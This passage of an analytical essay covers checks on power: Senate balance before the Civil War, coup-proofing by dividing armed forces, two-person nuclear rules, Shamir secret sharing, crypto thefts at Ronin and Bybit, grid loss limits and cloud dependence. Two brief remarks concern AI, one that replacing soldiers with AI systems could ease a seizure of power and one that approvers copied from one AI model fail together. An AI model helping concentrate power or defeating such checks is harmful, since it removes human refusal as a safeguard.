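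Weingast thinks these clauses would not have held against a determined antislavery majority. He argues that slaveholders relied instead on an informal rule that free and slave states should be equal in number. Every state has two senators, so equal numbers let either section block a national law. Each section had eight states by 1796, and Congress then admitted new states roughly in pairs until 1850. The veto mattered in 1846 and 1847, when the House voted to ban slavery from any land taken from Mexico and the ban failed in the Senate.

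The balance became harder to maintain because immigration made the North grow faster than the South, and the rising price of enslaved people made slavery unprofitable in much of the West. Democratic leaders tried and failed to admit Kansas as a slave state. Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 on a promise to stop slavery from spreading but leave it alone where it existed. Without their veto, slaveholders had only his word to rely on, and even if they believed him, he could not bind the next president. As a result, 11 of the 15 slave states seceded.

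The theory explains why a promise of moderation failed to reassure the South, which is puzzling if one looks only at Lincoln's programme. It explains the timing less well, because Congress admitted California as a free state in 1850 without admitting a slave state to match, ending the numerical balance in the Senate ten years before secession. Weingast nevertheless regards the Compromise of 1850 as preserving the rule. Perhaps slaveholders still expected new slave states or trusted their northern allies to vote with them, but then their security depended on more than the number of senators from each section.

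Enslaved people suffered for this stability. They numbered about 700,000 in 1790 and nearly four million in 1860. Limiting what a northern majority could do to slaveholders left slaveholders with almost unlimited power over the people they owned. The limit condition requires protection only for groups strong enough to wreck the constitution, so a constitution can satisfy it while giving powerless people no protection.

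After the Civil War, the dominant groups again made losing safe for each other at the expense of people outside the bargain. Mittal and Weingast date the return of self-enforcing democracy "for white males" to the Compromise of 1877. That settlement ended the use of federal troops to protect Black citizens in the South, and southern states went on to take the vote away from most Black men.

### The majoritarian objection

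Critics of such limits can point to problems besides slavery. A minority with a veto can keep privileges that most people want to end, block reforms whose supporters have repeatedly won elections, and prevent any change to the rule that gives it the veto. *When Should the Majority Rule?*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that people too often defend all limits on majorities as if they were equally valuable, which can preserve outdated institutions that distort elections and weaken democracy's legitimacy. It distinguishes limits that are essential to liberal democracy from those that are unnecessary or harmful to it, and proposes keeping only a small number of strong ones.

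Rodriguez and Weingast (2025), in *Constitutional Stability and the Role of Countermajoritarian Rules*, reply that majoritarians ignore the danger that a constitution will collapse. When majorities can act more freely, powerful groups stand to lose more from an election and are more likely to support a coup or secession. They argue that a constitution "does no one any good if it quickly fails", so majoritarians should accept limits that protect groups able to overthrow the system.

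This is a good argument against removing every limit, but it supports fewer limits than one might expect from the paper's title, which refers to loving "our Anti-democratic Constitution". It applies only to groups that could disrupt the constitution, and only while they can. A rule that once kept a dangerous faction loyal may now just give its successors an advantage. The argument also gives groups a reason to appear more dangerous than they are, since a credible threat of violence earns them protection.

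American history also contradicts the claim that early failure helps nobody. The constitution's failure in 1861 started a war that killed a great many people but freed those in slavery within about four years. A constitution that had kept slaveholders content would probably have let slavery last much longer.

The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric implies, because most majoritarians would keep courts and basic civil liberties, which also make it safer to lose. They have a harder disagreement about whether to give in when a group that can wreck the system demands something it has no right to. Rodriguez and Weingast's theory can be used to estimate the harm that refusing would cause, but not to decide whether refusing is justified despite that harm.

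*Political Accountability Under Alternative Institutional Regimes* (Stephenson and Nzelibe, 2010) finds that adding a veto need not change how likely policy is to change overall. Its model compares a president who decides alone, one who needs the consent of Congress, and one who may choose whether to seek it. Voters who fear a biased president can compensate by rewarding and punishing him unevenly at elections. They rely less on this crude method when Congress provides a check, which can offset the effect of the veto. The result assumes that voters adjust their behaviour, and it offers little comfort to someone whose reform a minority has blocked for decades.

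### Dividing the armed forces

Vetoes and limits on the winner are of little use if a general can seize the government. A successful coup is a decisive breach, because the plotters then control the courts that would have tried them. Many rulers try to prevent coups by dividing their forces, a practice known as counterbalancing. They maintain a presidential guard, a militarized police force or a militia under separate command from the regular army. No commander then controls all the troops, which caps what any one commander can do alone.

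De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, tests whether counterbalancing the army helps rulers defeat coups. Using new data that track countries' security forces over time, she statistically compares coups against rulers with and without counterweights to the army. She also uses 16 case studies to examine how soldiers behaved once a coup began. She finds that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance.

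De Bruin finds that this effect comes mainly from giving some soldiers a reason to resist, rather than from making it hard for officers to conspire undetected. Members of a presidential guard may lose their jobs or their lives if the army takes over, so they fight. This resembles Madison's combination of means and motive, except that the means are weapons instead of vetoes. The effect depends on soldiers who can refuse to join a coup, which is one reason why replacing them with AI systems could make it easier to seize power.

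Counterbalancing seems much less effective at discouraging coup attempts. In a Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) review of De Bruin's later book, the reviewer says his own research left him unimpressed with counterbalancing's ability to prevent coups, and that her findings are consistent with this. In the terms used for robbery, the evidence supports damage limitation better than deterrence. This is surprising, because if plotters weigh their chances, a lower chance of success should deter some of them. But rulers who fear a coup are the most likely to create extra forces, so a simple comparison could miss a real deterrent effect because rulers with counterweights were in more danger to begin with.

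The same selection problem affects the result on success, though the direction of the bias is harder to guess. If counterweights deter the weakest plotters, the remaining attempts would be stronger, and the true effect on success would be larger than it looks. The reviewer also wanted to see whether the result holds under other measures of counterbalancing, which is reasonable because researchers have to judge which police units and militias could fight an army.

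Creating a counterweight to the army can provoke the coup it is meant to prevent. De Bruin (2020) finds in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* that resentment within the regular military can lead to new coup attempts. The danger is likely to be greatest while the new force is forming, when the army can see its own position weakening but the new force is not yet strong enough to stop a coup. In Ghana, President Kwame Nkrumah built up a guard regiment outside the army's normal command, and army officers resented its better equipment. They overthrew him in February 1966. The guard fought back at his official residence but surrendered within hours.

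A ruler might reduce this danger by waiting until the army cannot easily retaliate. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) builds on research that finds timing essential, and examines how a failed coup affects a dictator's efforts to divide his forces. A failed coup could give him an opportunity because the most dangerous officers may be dead, in prison or in exile, though few rulers would choose to wait for one.

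Dividing an army can also make it worse at fighting. In a doctoral dissertation on protecting regimes from coups, Powell finds that such measures do prevent coups, a more favourable conclusion than the PRIO reviewer's. But he also finds that authoritarian leaders who rely heavily on these measures while facing a high risk of a coup are more likely to face an insurgency. He theorizes that the measures weaken the state's ability to mobilize against rebels, and that a leader who especially fears his own officers will tolerate a growing rebellion rather than give them the power to defeat it.

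## Requiring several people to approve an action

Multi-party authorization allows an action, such as a payment or a missile launch, only if several people or systems approve it. Just as dividing an army keeps one commander from controlling all its troops, this rule keeps one person acting alone from gaining anything from the actions it covers. Several people acting together can still gain as much as before.

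### Two people for every nuclear weapon

The U.S. Air Force (2020) does not let anyone work alone on a nuclear weapon or its critical components. Its two-person rule is meant to stop a person working alone from making a mistake or tampering, and to ensure that someone notices an attempt. Both people must have passed a reliability screening and know the task well enough to spot an error promptly. Each must step in to stop a wrong or unauthorized act. Anyone who learns that a person had the chance to tamper while alone must report it, even if nothing seems damaged.

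Locks and distance help enforce the two-man rule. During maintenance at some missile sites, two combination locks secure a door, and no team member may know both combinations. In American silos, the two launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in time, according to President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, an online reference entry.

The Air Force's procedure for launching land-based missiles makes an unauthorized launch very difficult without letting a few officers block an authorized one. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) explains that each squadron of 50 missiles has five crews of two officers. Both officers in a crew turn their keys to cast its vote, and two votes launch the missiles. Four rogue officers could not launch them on their own, because the unlock codes arrive with the launch order. Once a genuine order arrives, at least one officer in each of four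 crews would have to refuse to stop the launch.

### The president's sole authority

The two-person rule covers the people who handle and launch nuclear weapons, but not the decision to use them. Only the president can order their use. The Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers, explains that he needs nobody's agreement and that neither the military nor Congress can overrule him. He proves his identity with a code on a card, and the Pentagon can send his order to the launch crews about a minute later.

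Officers must refuse an illegal order, but a crew in an underground bunker cannot know why the president gave it or whether the country is under attack. Only the senior officers who receive his call have enough information to object. General Robert Kehler, a former head of the command responsible for nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that these officers would question an order that came out of nowhere, and that he could not imagine them simply obeying an illegal one. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon official who worked on nuclear plans, agrees that a sudden peacetime launch is unlikely. He sees much less protection against a president who behaves erratically during a war, when it is easier to argue that a strike is lawful.

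Two officials have tried to add a second approval informally. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by President Nixon's behaviour, told officers to check any nuclear launch order with him or the secretary of state. Near the end of President Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, then the country's most senior officer, asked to be called about any such order. Neither man had the authority to block an order, so the officers could legally have ignored them.

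The U.S. president's sole authority over nuclear weapons began partly as a cap on the military. President Truman took control of atomic weapons in August 1945 because he did not want a general to use them rashly. The policy still limits everyone else, but the president's own power over the weapons has no comparable limit.

Speed is the main argument for letting the US president decide alone. Missiles from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and detection and launch procedures might leave him less than 10 minutes to choose a response. This argument is strong for retaliation but weak for first use, which means launching a nuclear strike before the enemy does. Bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would restrict first use. Requiring another official to agree to first use would usually take little time, although an official whom the president can dismiss might not be much of a check. An enemy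 might also conclude that the United States had become less likely to strike first, which matters to those who think uncertainty about a first strike deters attacks.

### Splitting a key

Joint approval of a digital action needs an equivalent of the two launch keys. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir, a cryptographer, instead uses a short calculation to divide a secret number, such as a digital key, among n people so that any k of them can rebuild it, while fewer than k learn nothing about it.

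Suppose a company wants any two of its three directors to be able to recover the code 5. It picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at 5, such as y = 5 + 3x. It then gives each director one point on the line:

| Director | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 8 |
| Ben | 2 | 11 |
| Carla | 3 | 14 |

Ann and Ben can draw the line through their two points and see that it crosses the axis at 5. Ann can't work this out alone, because lines through her point can cross the axis anywhere. Shamir's method keeps only the remainders after dividing by a prime number, which makes every possible code equally likely to someone with a single point. To require three directors, the company would use a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general, to require k people, it would use a curve that takes k points to determine.

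With a three-of-five scheme, the company can lose two pieces and still recover the key, and a thief with two pieces learns nothing about the key. The company can also help guard against gradual theft by issuing a new set of pieces for the same key. A thief who steals one piece before the change and two after it cannot combine them.

Shamir suggests giving important people more pieces of the signing key. If signing a cheque takes three pieces, a company president who holds three can sign alone, and a vice-president who holds two needs only one colleague. This is convenient, but it removes the cap on the president.

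Secret sharing also controls only who can rebuild the key, not how they use it. In Shamir's example, a machine collects pieces from three executives, rebuilds the company's signature key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. The executives have to trust that the machine signs the cheque they meant to approve.

### What a conspiracy costs

Requiring joint approval forces conspirators to share the gain from a breach. Suppose a breach is worth $30 million and each insider who takes part expects punishment and lost future income to total $10 million. One insider acting alone would expect to gain $20 million overall. If the action needs four people, no split can make it worthwhile for all of them, because they expect to lose $40 million between them and have only $30 million to share.

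The compliance condition now requires the attainable gain G to be no larger than the conspirators' combined expected costs. A breach worth $50 million would be profitable for four conspirators, so the number of approvers has to rise with the amount at stake. Who the approvers are also matters. If three of the four are about to retire abroad and expect to lose only $5 million each, the total cost falls to $25 million and the $30 million breach becomes profitable again. A boss may not need to share the money if the other approvers work for him and sign whatever he sends them.

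A ringleader also has to reveal the plan to people who might report it. If each of three recruits has a 20% chance of reporting him, the chance that at least one does is about 49%. His risk is smaller if he can choose whom to approach. Suppose one employee in ten would join and he knows which ones. If the rule requires approval from three particular colleagues, the chance that all three are willing is 0.1%. If any three of nine colleagues can approve, the chance that at least three are willing is about 5%. A larger pool of approvers makes it easier to get approval when people are away, but it also gives a ringleader more candidates.

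None of this deters an outsider who deceives the approvers or takes over their keys. He does not have to pay them or tell them his plan, so he keeps the whole $30 million.

### Failures that approvers share

Suppose each of two approvers lets a bad payment through 1% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will approve the same bad payment only 0.01% of the time. If there is also a 0.5% chance that something defeats both of them, such as a false record they both rely on, the chance that the payment goes through rises 51-fold, to about 0.51%. A third equally careful approver would barely help, because the shared failure would still let through about 0.5% of bad payments. Halving the chance of the shared failure would nearly halve the total.

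A single cause can make several approvers fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The number of approvals is therefore a poor guide to safety when the approvers have the same employer, use the same software or are copies of one AI model.

#### Ronin

The Ronin Network, which handles payments for the online game Axie Infinity, lost about $622 million in March 2022, according to Fortune (2022). A withdrawal needed approval from five of nine validators, which are computers that check transactions. Sky Mavis, the company behind the network, ran four of them, so in principle it could not approve a withdrawal alone.

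Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains how Sky Mavis gained access to a fifth approval. In November 2021, when the network was overloaded, a separate organization linked to the game let Sky Mavis approve some transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody cancelled the permission. Hackers who broke into Sky Mavis's systems three months later could therefore obtain all five approvals.

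The rule assumed that five approvals would have to come from at least two independent parties. To check this, as with position limits, someone has to add up the approvals that each party controls, including any it can give on another's behalf, and keep each party's total below the threshold.

Sky Mavis called the small number of validators the root cause and planned to expand to more than 100. Adding validators would help only if independent parties ran them. The company also raised the number of required approvals from five to eight, which would have stopped thieves who had only five.

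Nobody noticed the theft for six days, until a user could not withdraw money. In Ronin's *Back to Building*, the company admits it had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals and promises that future withdrawals of this size will need human approval. A strict limit on the running total of automatic withdrawals could have reduced the loss even with all five approvals compromised.

#### Bybit

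On or about 21 February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korean hackers. Several people, including the chief executive, Ben Zhou, had to sign each transfer. CSIS's *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation* explains that the hackers tampered with the software the signers used so that the transaction looked legitimate. The signers approved it, which sent the money to the hackers.

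Bybit had several real approvers, but they all relied on false information from the same software. The rule depended on each signer being able to see what he was approving. Adding signers who used the same software would have made little difference, but a signer who checked the transaction on an unrelated system might have stopped it.

S&P Global's *Digital Assets Brief* (2025) attributes the size of the loss to Bybit's pooling of customers' assets in one wallet. Spreading them over several wallets would have capped the gain from each false transaction. But the hackers might have used the same deception on every wallet, so Bybit would also have needed separate software or a delay between transfers.

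Both thefts show the limits of deterring thieves by making them split the gain. The FBI also attributes the Ronin theft to North Korean hackers, who are mostly out of reach of foreign courts and so had little reason to fear punishment. They did not have to share the money with the people whose approvals they used. According to CSIS, thieves laundered at least $160 million of the money stolen from Bybit within 48 hours.

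#### Larger thefts and larger groups

*How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) reports that thieves took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, surpassing Bybit's loss as the largest cryptocurrency theft. The thieves did not need to steal a key, as the title of Security Buzz's *The Biggest Crypto Heist Ever Didn't Need a Single Stolen Key* (2026) indicates. Protecting the keys does not help if thieves can get the exchange to sign their transactions.

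The theft from the currency-swapping service Chainflip the following month was much smaller, but it illustrates common-cause failure more clearly. White's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* notes that signing a transaction was supposed to require 100 of the service's 150 key holders. Onchain Diary's *Chainflip* reports the company's explanation that the thief exploited one flaw in software on the holders' machines. If so, a threshold of 100 gave little more protection than a much smaller one, because the same flaw exposed many pieces of the key.

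### Whether the second person really checks

An approver can also fail by signing without checking the request. The Bybit transfer doesn't test this well, because even an attentive signer would have seen a false description. But Bybit (2025) described the transfer as part of a scheduled move between its own wallets, the kind of request approvers have least reason to question. S&P Global notes that the signers were senior staff, so seniority did not prevent the mistake.

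Missile crews check whether a launch order is authentic by comparing its codes with codes from a locked safe, but they do not check whether the order is justified. Peter Feaver, a political scientist and former White House official, told the Senate in 2017 that officers presume orders from the proper authority to be legal. Requiring a second officer therefore protects well against a forged order or a rogue colleague, but very little against a bad decision by the president.

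A reviewer can also find a problem and fail to stop it. Credit Suisse's analysts recognized the danger from Archegos weeks before the firm defaulted, but the bank kept trading with it. The Air Force's rule handles this better because it requires the second person both to understand the task and to intervene, but the rule does not show how often people do so.

These examples cannot show how often second reviewers catch bad requests, because refused payments rarely make the news. An organization could measure this by sending its approvers fake requests that they should reject and counting how many they approve.

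Whether a second reviewer improves security may depend on how much each reviewer relies on the other. Suppose one reviewer working alone catches 90% of bad requests, but two who share the responsibility are less careful and catch only 60% each. Even if their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 84%, fewer than the single reviewer. These numbers are invented, but they show how adding a reviewer can reduce security. Having each reviewer decide before seeing the other's answer, and recording who approved what, should make it harder for either to leave the work to the other.

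### Lost keys and emergencies

A rule that requires everyone's approval is the hardest to break, but it also lets any one person's absence or refusal block legitimate action. If each of five people has a 5% chance of losing his piece of a key, and the losses are independent, the chance of being locked out is about 23% when all five pieces are needed and about 0.1% when any three are enough. Requiring only three pieces also helps thieves, who then have fewer to steal. Shamir notes that disagreement can also stop a group from doing anything if every member has a veto.

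Even well-guarded credentials go missing. Knight-Boyle recounts that President Clinton reportedly lost his nuclear authorization code for months. After President Reagan was shot in 1981, hospital staff threw away the clothes that held his code, and the FBI later recovered it from a bin. The code proves a president's identity and does not launch anything by itself, but losing it during an attack could use up some of the few minutes available.

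Ronin faced the same trade-off. Sky Mavis had kept its threshold at five of nine because some validators fell behind or stopped working properly. With a threshold of eight, two faulty validators are enough to block every withdrawal. Such delays may be acceptable when the alternative is losing several hundred million dollars, but they give the company a reason to lower the threshold again when customers complain.

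A joint-approval rule is hardest to follow in an emergency. The Air Force allows an exception to its two-person rule when there is an immediate threat to people's safety or a weapon's security. A war exercise does not count as an emergency, and the unit must report each real emergency. These conditions make the exception harder to abuse.

The exceptions to presidential control of nuclear weapons were much more dangerous. In the 1950s the United States had little early warning, and a president might not have been able to reach his forces in time. In 1956 President Eisenhower authorized air defence forces in advance to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. By 1959 he had extended this authority to certain commanders facing other major attacks, if they could not reach him in time. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, warned in 1961 that a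 commander in that position "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative".

Other standing orders provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. President Johnson revised these orders in 1968 to make them less automatic, and later governments gradually withdrew the authority commanders had been given in advance. Knight-Boyle attributes this partly to better warning and communications. Once presidents could learn of an attack and reach their forces within minutes, they had less reason to let anyone else act without them.

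## Limits on dependence in power grids, software and communications

Requiring several people to approve an action protects an organization from its own members, but it does not protect customers if the whole organization breaks down or stops serving them. Customers can withstand this only if they depend on each supplier for no more than they could replace or do without at short notice. Power grids have limits of this kind, but most users of software, cloud computing and satellite communications do not.

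### The largest loss a grid must survive

Power stations have to produce electricity at almost exactly the rate customers use it. Britain's alternating current runs at 50 hertz (Hz), or cycles a second, and this frequency falls when a power station suddenly shuts down. The inertia of heavy spinning generators slows the fall for a few seconds. Batteries and standby power stations then automatically raise their output, a service called frequency response. If the frequency still drops to 48.8 Hz, relays start cutting off customers to save the rest of the grid.

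Frequency response costs money, so the operator cannot hold enough for every possible disaster. Great Britain therefore limits the power that a single fault can remove to 1,320 megawatts (MW) for ordinary faults and 1,800 MW for rarer ones. A developer who wants to connect more than that has to divide the connection so that no single fault can remove all of it. From hour to hour, the operator holds enough response to cover the largest single loss possible at the time, which is often well below the limit.

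Both limits date from April 2014, when the limit for ordinary faults rose from 1,000 MW. National Grid's *GSR015 Industry Consultation* (2013) explains that covering larger losses would cost more, but that easier access to the grid justified it. All customers share the extra cost, although only the largest plants make it necessary. The limit has a firmer basis than the 25% cap on bank lending, because engineers can calculate how far the frequency will fall after a given loss.

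### The British outage of 9 August 2019

At 4:52 p.m. on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. According to National Grid ESO (2020), then the grid operator, protective equipment cleared the fault in under 0.1 seconds, and losing some small generators was normal for such a strike. But within seconds the Hornsea offshore wind farm and a gas-fired power station at Little Barford also cut their output. The table gives the operator's estimate of each loss.

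| Loss | MW | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Small generators, after the lightning strike | 150 | 150 |
| Hornsea wind farm | 737 | 887 |
| Little Barford steam turbine | 244 | 1,131 |
| Small generators, as the frequency fell | 350 | 1,481 |
| First Little Barford gas turbine, about a minute later | 210 | 1,691 |
| Second Little Barford gas turbine, about 30 seconds after that | 187 | 1,878 |

The operator held about 1,000 MW of frequency response. The largest single loss it expected was 967 MW, from three generators near Saltend in Yorkshire. Utility Week reports that the energy regulator, Ofgem, thought this left a "narrow margin for error" even for that loss alone. The frequency fell to 49.1 Hz and had begun to recover when the first gas turbine shut down. It then fell to 48.8 Hz, and relays cut off more than a million customers. They had power again within about 45 minutes, but software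 flaws on some trains delayed rail passengers for much longer.

Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) attributes the outage to the combination of the two large losses and the smaller local ones. No single plant had exceeded the limit. The limit is based on the assumption that large failures happen one at a time, but the lightning strike was a common cause of several at once. Some companies providing frequency response also delivered about a quarter less than they should have, according to Current±'s *Blackout investigation what went wrong at Hornsea One and Little Barford*. Ofgem does not think full delivery would have kept everyone connected.

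The small generators are harder to deal with than the large ones because nobody had an accurate count of them. Their safety switches disconnect them when they detect a nearby fault or a rapid change in frequency, so they are most likely to stop when the grid most needs them. Networks' *What can we learn from August 9th?* points out that the local distribution companies still lacked detailed monitoring of these generators, so the figures for them are only estimates. Ofgem later put the loss of small generation across the whole event at 1,300 MW or more, compared with the operator's figure of 500 MW. As with nickel on the London Metal Exchange, the problem was a large total made up of small amounts, which a limit on each large plant did not cover.

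Ofgem's *Companies pay £10.5 million over 9 August power cut* reports that the owners of Hornsea and Little Barford each agreed to pay £4.5 million. The more lasting change was a new annual report by the grid operator, now called the National Energy System Operator (NESO). It estimates how likely different combined losses are and what it would cost to cover them. Under the current policy, NESO covers the failure of any single large unit and buys extra response to cover some combined losses.

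Such estimates are hard to check because the worst combinations are rare. NESO's 2025 report proposed cutting the minimum inertia on the grid by about 15% to save money. After consulting the industry and an independent reviewer, Ofgem said in December 2025 that it could not reach a definite conclusion and asked for more evidence. Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025) records that Ofgem approved the policy in May 2026. Only about a third of the 15 organizations that responded to the consultation had supported it.

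### Data centres in Texas

The Texas grid faces the opposite danger, which is losing too many customers at once. Data centres and cryptocurrency mines protect their equipment by switching to backup power within milliseconds when the voltage dips. Power stations then produce more than the remaining customers use, and the frequency rises. If it rises far enough, generators may shut down to avoid damage and cause a blackout. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, calculates that this becomes a risk when more than 3,200 MW of demand disconnects at once.

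ERCOT bases this figure on simulations of difficult moments. ERCOT's *FAQ* (2025) describes an early study that used conditions at 2:47 a.m. on 12 March 2024, when the running power stations had unusually little room to reduce their output. ERCOT raised the threshold from the 2,600 MW it was using in September 2025 to 3,200 MW that December, which suggests that the figure is far from exact.

The 3,200 MW cap is not yet a binding planning rule. ERCOT's *Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load* (2024) originally proposed that no single fault be allowed to disconnect more than 1,000 MW, and ERCOT raised that limit in June 2026. Its technical advisory committee backed the rule on 18 November 2026, but the board has not yet voted. Under the August draft in ERCOT's *PGRR Comments* (2026), ERCOT would review the cap at least every two years. If grid improvements costing less than $200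 million could not keep a possible loss below the cap, ERCOT could limit new connections or order existing customers to use less power.

Two narrower rules already apply. Huang (2026), in *PGRR 122 Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load*, explains that projects submitted for study since June 2025 may not connect in a way that lets one fault directly cut off more than 1,000 MW. Since 1 August 2026, new data centres and cryptocurrency mines must also ride through brief disturbances. For example, if the voltage falls to 60% of normal for up to half a second, they must stay connected and return to at least 90% of their earlier consumption within two seconds of the voltage recovering. ERCOT can disconnect a site that fails and endangers the grid.

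The immediate danger comes from sites that were operating or well advanced by 14 November 2025, which the ride-through rule exempts. In *Final Ad Hoc Interim Voltage Ride-Through Assessment for Large Loads* (Cheng, 2026), ERCOT identifies four groups of sites that one fault could disconnect together. If they used all the power ERCOT has approved for them, the groups would lose between 5,438 and 5,957 MW. No group yet uses as much as 3,200 MW, and ERCOT warns in *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026) that it may restrict them if they approach that level.

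ERCOT defends the cap even though the largest loss it had observed from such sites in a single event by July 2025 was only 432 MW. It says that no severe fault had recently occurred where it would affect many of them. Events in Virginia support this caution. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) reports that about 3,000 MW of data centres left the grid on 22 July 2026 after a fault on one transmission line. The frequency jumped across the eastern United States before control systems restored it. The Texan grid is much smaller than the eastern one, so a loss of that size would be more dangerous there.

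The industry objects mainly to the cost. The head of the Texas Blockchain Council said compliance would cost her members $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt (Webb, 2026, *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*). Industrial customers also dispute ERCOT's authority to regulate them and may sue. But by April 2026 developers had asked to connect more than 375,000 MW of data centres and similar sites by 2030, over four times the Texas grid's current peak demand. Even if they build only a small part of this, ERCOT will need either the ride-through rule or much tighter limits on connections.

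### One faulty update

No equivalent limit applies to security software. On 19 July 2024 the American company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running Falcon, its program for detecting attacks. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Hospitals postponed treatment, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

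The CrowdStrike outage affected less than 1% of all Windows machines, so a cap on the company's share of computers would have had to be implausibly strict to prevent it. The outage did so much damage because those machines belonged disproportionately to airlines, hospitals and banks. Megawatts are a good measure of what a grid loses, but counting computers doesn't show how much an outage disrupts, because a computer that schedules airline crews matters far more than one in a home. A useful cap would have to apply to essential services, which are much harder to count.

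A simpler safeguard is to limit how many machines one update can reach before anyone knows whether it works. CrowdStrike's review found that its testing software had missed an error in the update, which the company then sent to all the affected customers at once. If the company had sent it to 1% of them first, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since adopted staged releases and lets customers delay updates of this type. But a slow release leaves some customers exposed to new attacks for longer.

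Contracts can also cap a supplier's liability far below a customer's losses. Delta put its losses from the CrowdStrike outage at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract limited the company's liability to less than $10 million. Delta sued, and in May 2025 a judge in Georgia let most of the case proceed. Even if Delta wins, most other victims are unlikely to recover anything close to their losses.

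### Supervising suppliers without capping them

Financial regulators have responded to this kind of dependence by supervising technology suppliers. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets EU regulators designate suppliers as critical to finance. In November 2025 they named 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Regulators can inspect these suppliers and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to provide information or allow inspections faces daily fines of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. If a supplier ignores a recommendation, national regulators can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using it.

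Britain's version took longer to start. Parliament created the framework in 2023 and the detailed rules took effect in January 2025, but they applied to no supplier until the Treasury designated one. The Treasury named the first four in July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) lists them as subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The Bank of England and two other regulators have supervised them since 13 July and can set rules, demand information, investigate and, as a last resort, bar a supplier from serving financial firms. Lewis Silkin expects further designations.

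Neither regime limits a supplier's share of the market. Banks may run all their computing on one cloud, even though their lending to any one borrower is capped. The EU law requires banks to assess this dependence and plan how they would leave a supplier. Its preamble rejects rigid caps because they might hinder business and restrict freedom of contract. Supervision can make a failure less likely or help firms recover sooner, but it doesn't reduce the number of firms a failure would affect at once. In October 2025 a software fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted Lloyds Bank and the British tax authority, among many others.

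The threat to bar a supplier has the same weakness as the threat to close a giant bank. If most banks depend on one cloud provider, a regulator that suddenly banned it could cause the disruption it was trying to prevent. The threat is believable only if the banks can switch to another provider. The British regime has been operating for less than five months, so there is little evidence yet of how its regulators will use their powers.

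### Several weak suppliers or one strong one

The main objection to capping a supplier's share is that customers would have to use worse suppliers. Amazon and Microsoft can afford security teams that a small cloud company cannot. Suppose one supplier serves every bank and has a 1% chance of a serious failure each year. A cap replaces it with four weaker suppliers that each serve a quarter of the banks and have a 3% chance of failing. The share of banks that loses service in an average year rises from 1% to 3%. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one supplier fails rises to about 11%, but the chance that every bank loses service in the same year falls from 1% to less than one in a million.

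With these numbers, the cap is worthwhile only if losing a quarter of the banks does less than about a twelfth as much harm as losing them all. That is plausible for payments, since most people could still use another bank's card or cash machine. It is much less plausible for hospitals, because a patient whose hospital has lost its records gains little from another hospital's working computers. It is also doubtful for stolen data, which a thief can sell whether or not the other suppliers are secure.

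The objection is weak for a power grid, because a loss that the reserve can cover does almost no harm to customers. Elsewhere, a cap on market share without spare capacity may only replace rare disasters with frequent smaller ones. To benefit from a second cloud, a bank has to keep up-to-date copies of its systems there and practise moving to it, which is expensive. It also has to check that the two clouds don't rely on the same software.

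A cap on a cloud provider's market share would force existing customers to move, whereas a grid operator can refuse a new connection. Regulators would have to decide which banks must leave a popular supplier, and moving them carries its own risk of failure. Requiring tested backups for essential services therefore seems a better first step than a cap.

### When the owner decides

Ukraine has experienced both the weakness of a smaller supplier and the power of a dominant one. About an hour before Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on the American company Viasat's satellite network, which Ukraine's military used. Western governments blamed Russia. Elon Musk's company SpaceX then supplied Starlink, whose thousands of satellites proved much harder to disrupt. Ukrainian forces came to rely on it to communicate and fly drones.

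SpaceX did not provide service near Russian-occupied Crimea when Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet there with naval drones in 2022. Musk has confirmed that he refused a request to activate it, saying that SpaceX would otherwise have been complicit in a major act of war. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off existing coverage. Isaacson later corrected this, saying the Ukrainians had wrongly believed that the service already worked there.

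In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the order, that Musk told an engineer to cut Starlink coverage in parts of Ukraine, including the Kherson region, during a counteroffensive in late September 2022. A Ukrainian military official told Reuters that troops lost contact and that an attempt to surround Russian forces at Beryslav stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not answer detailed questions. No public record establishes whether Musk gave the order or how much it affected the fighting.

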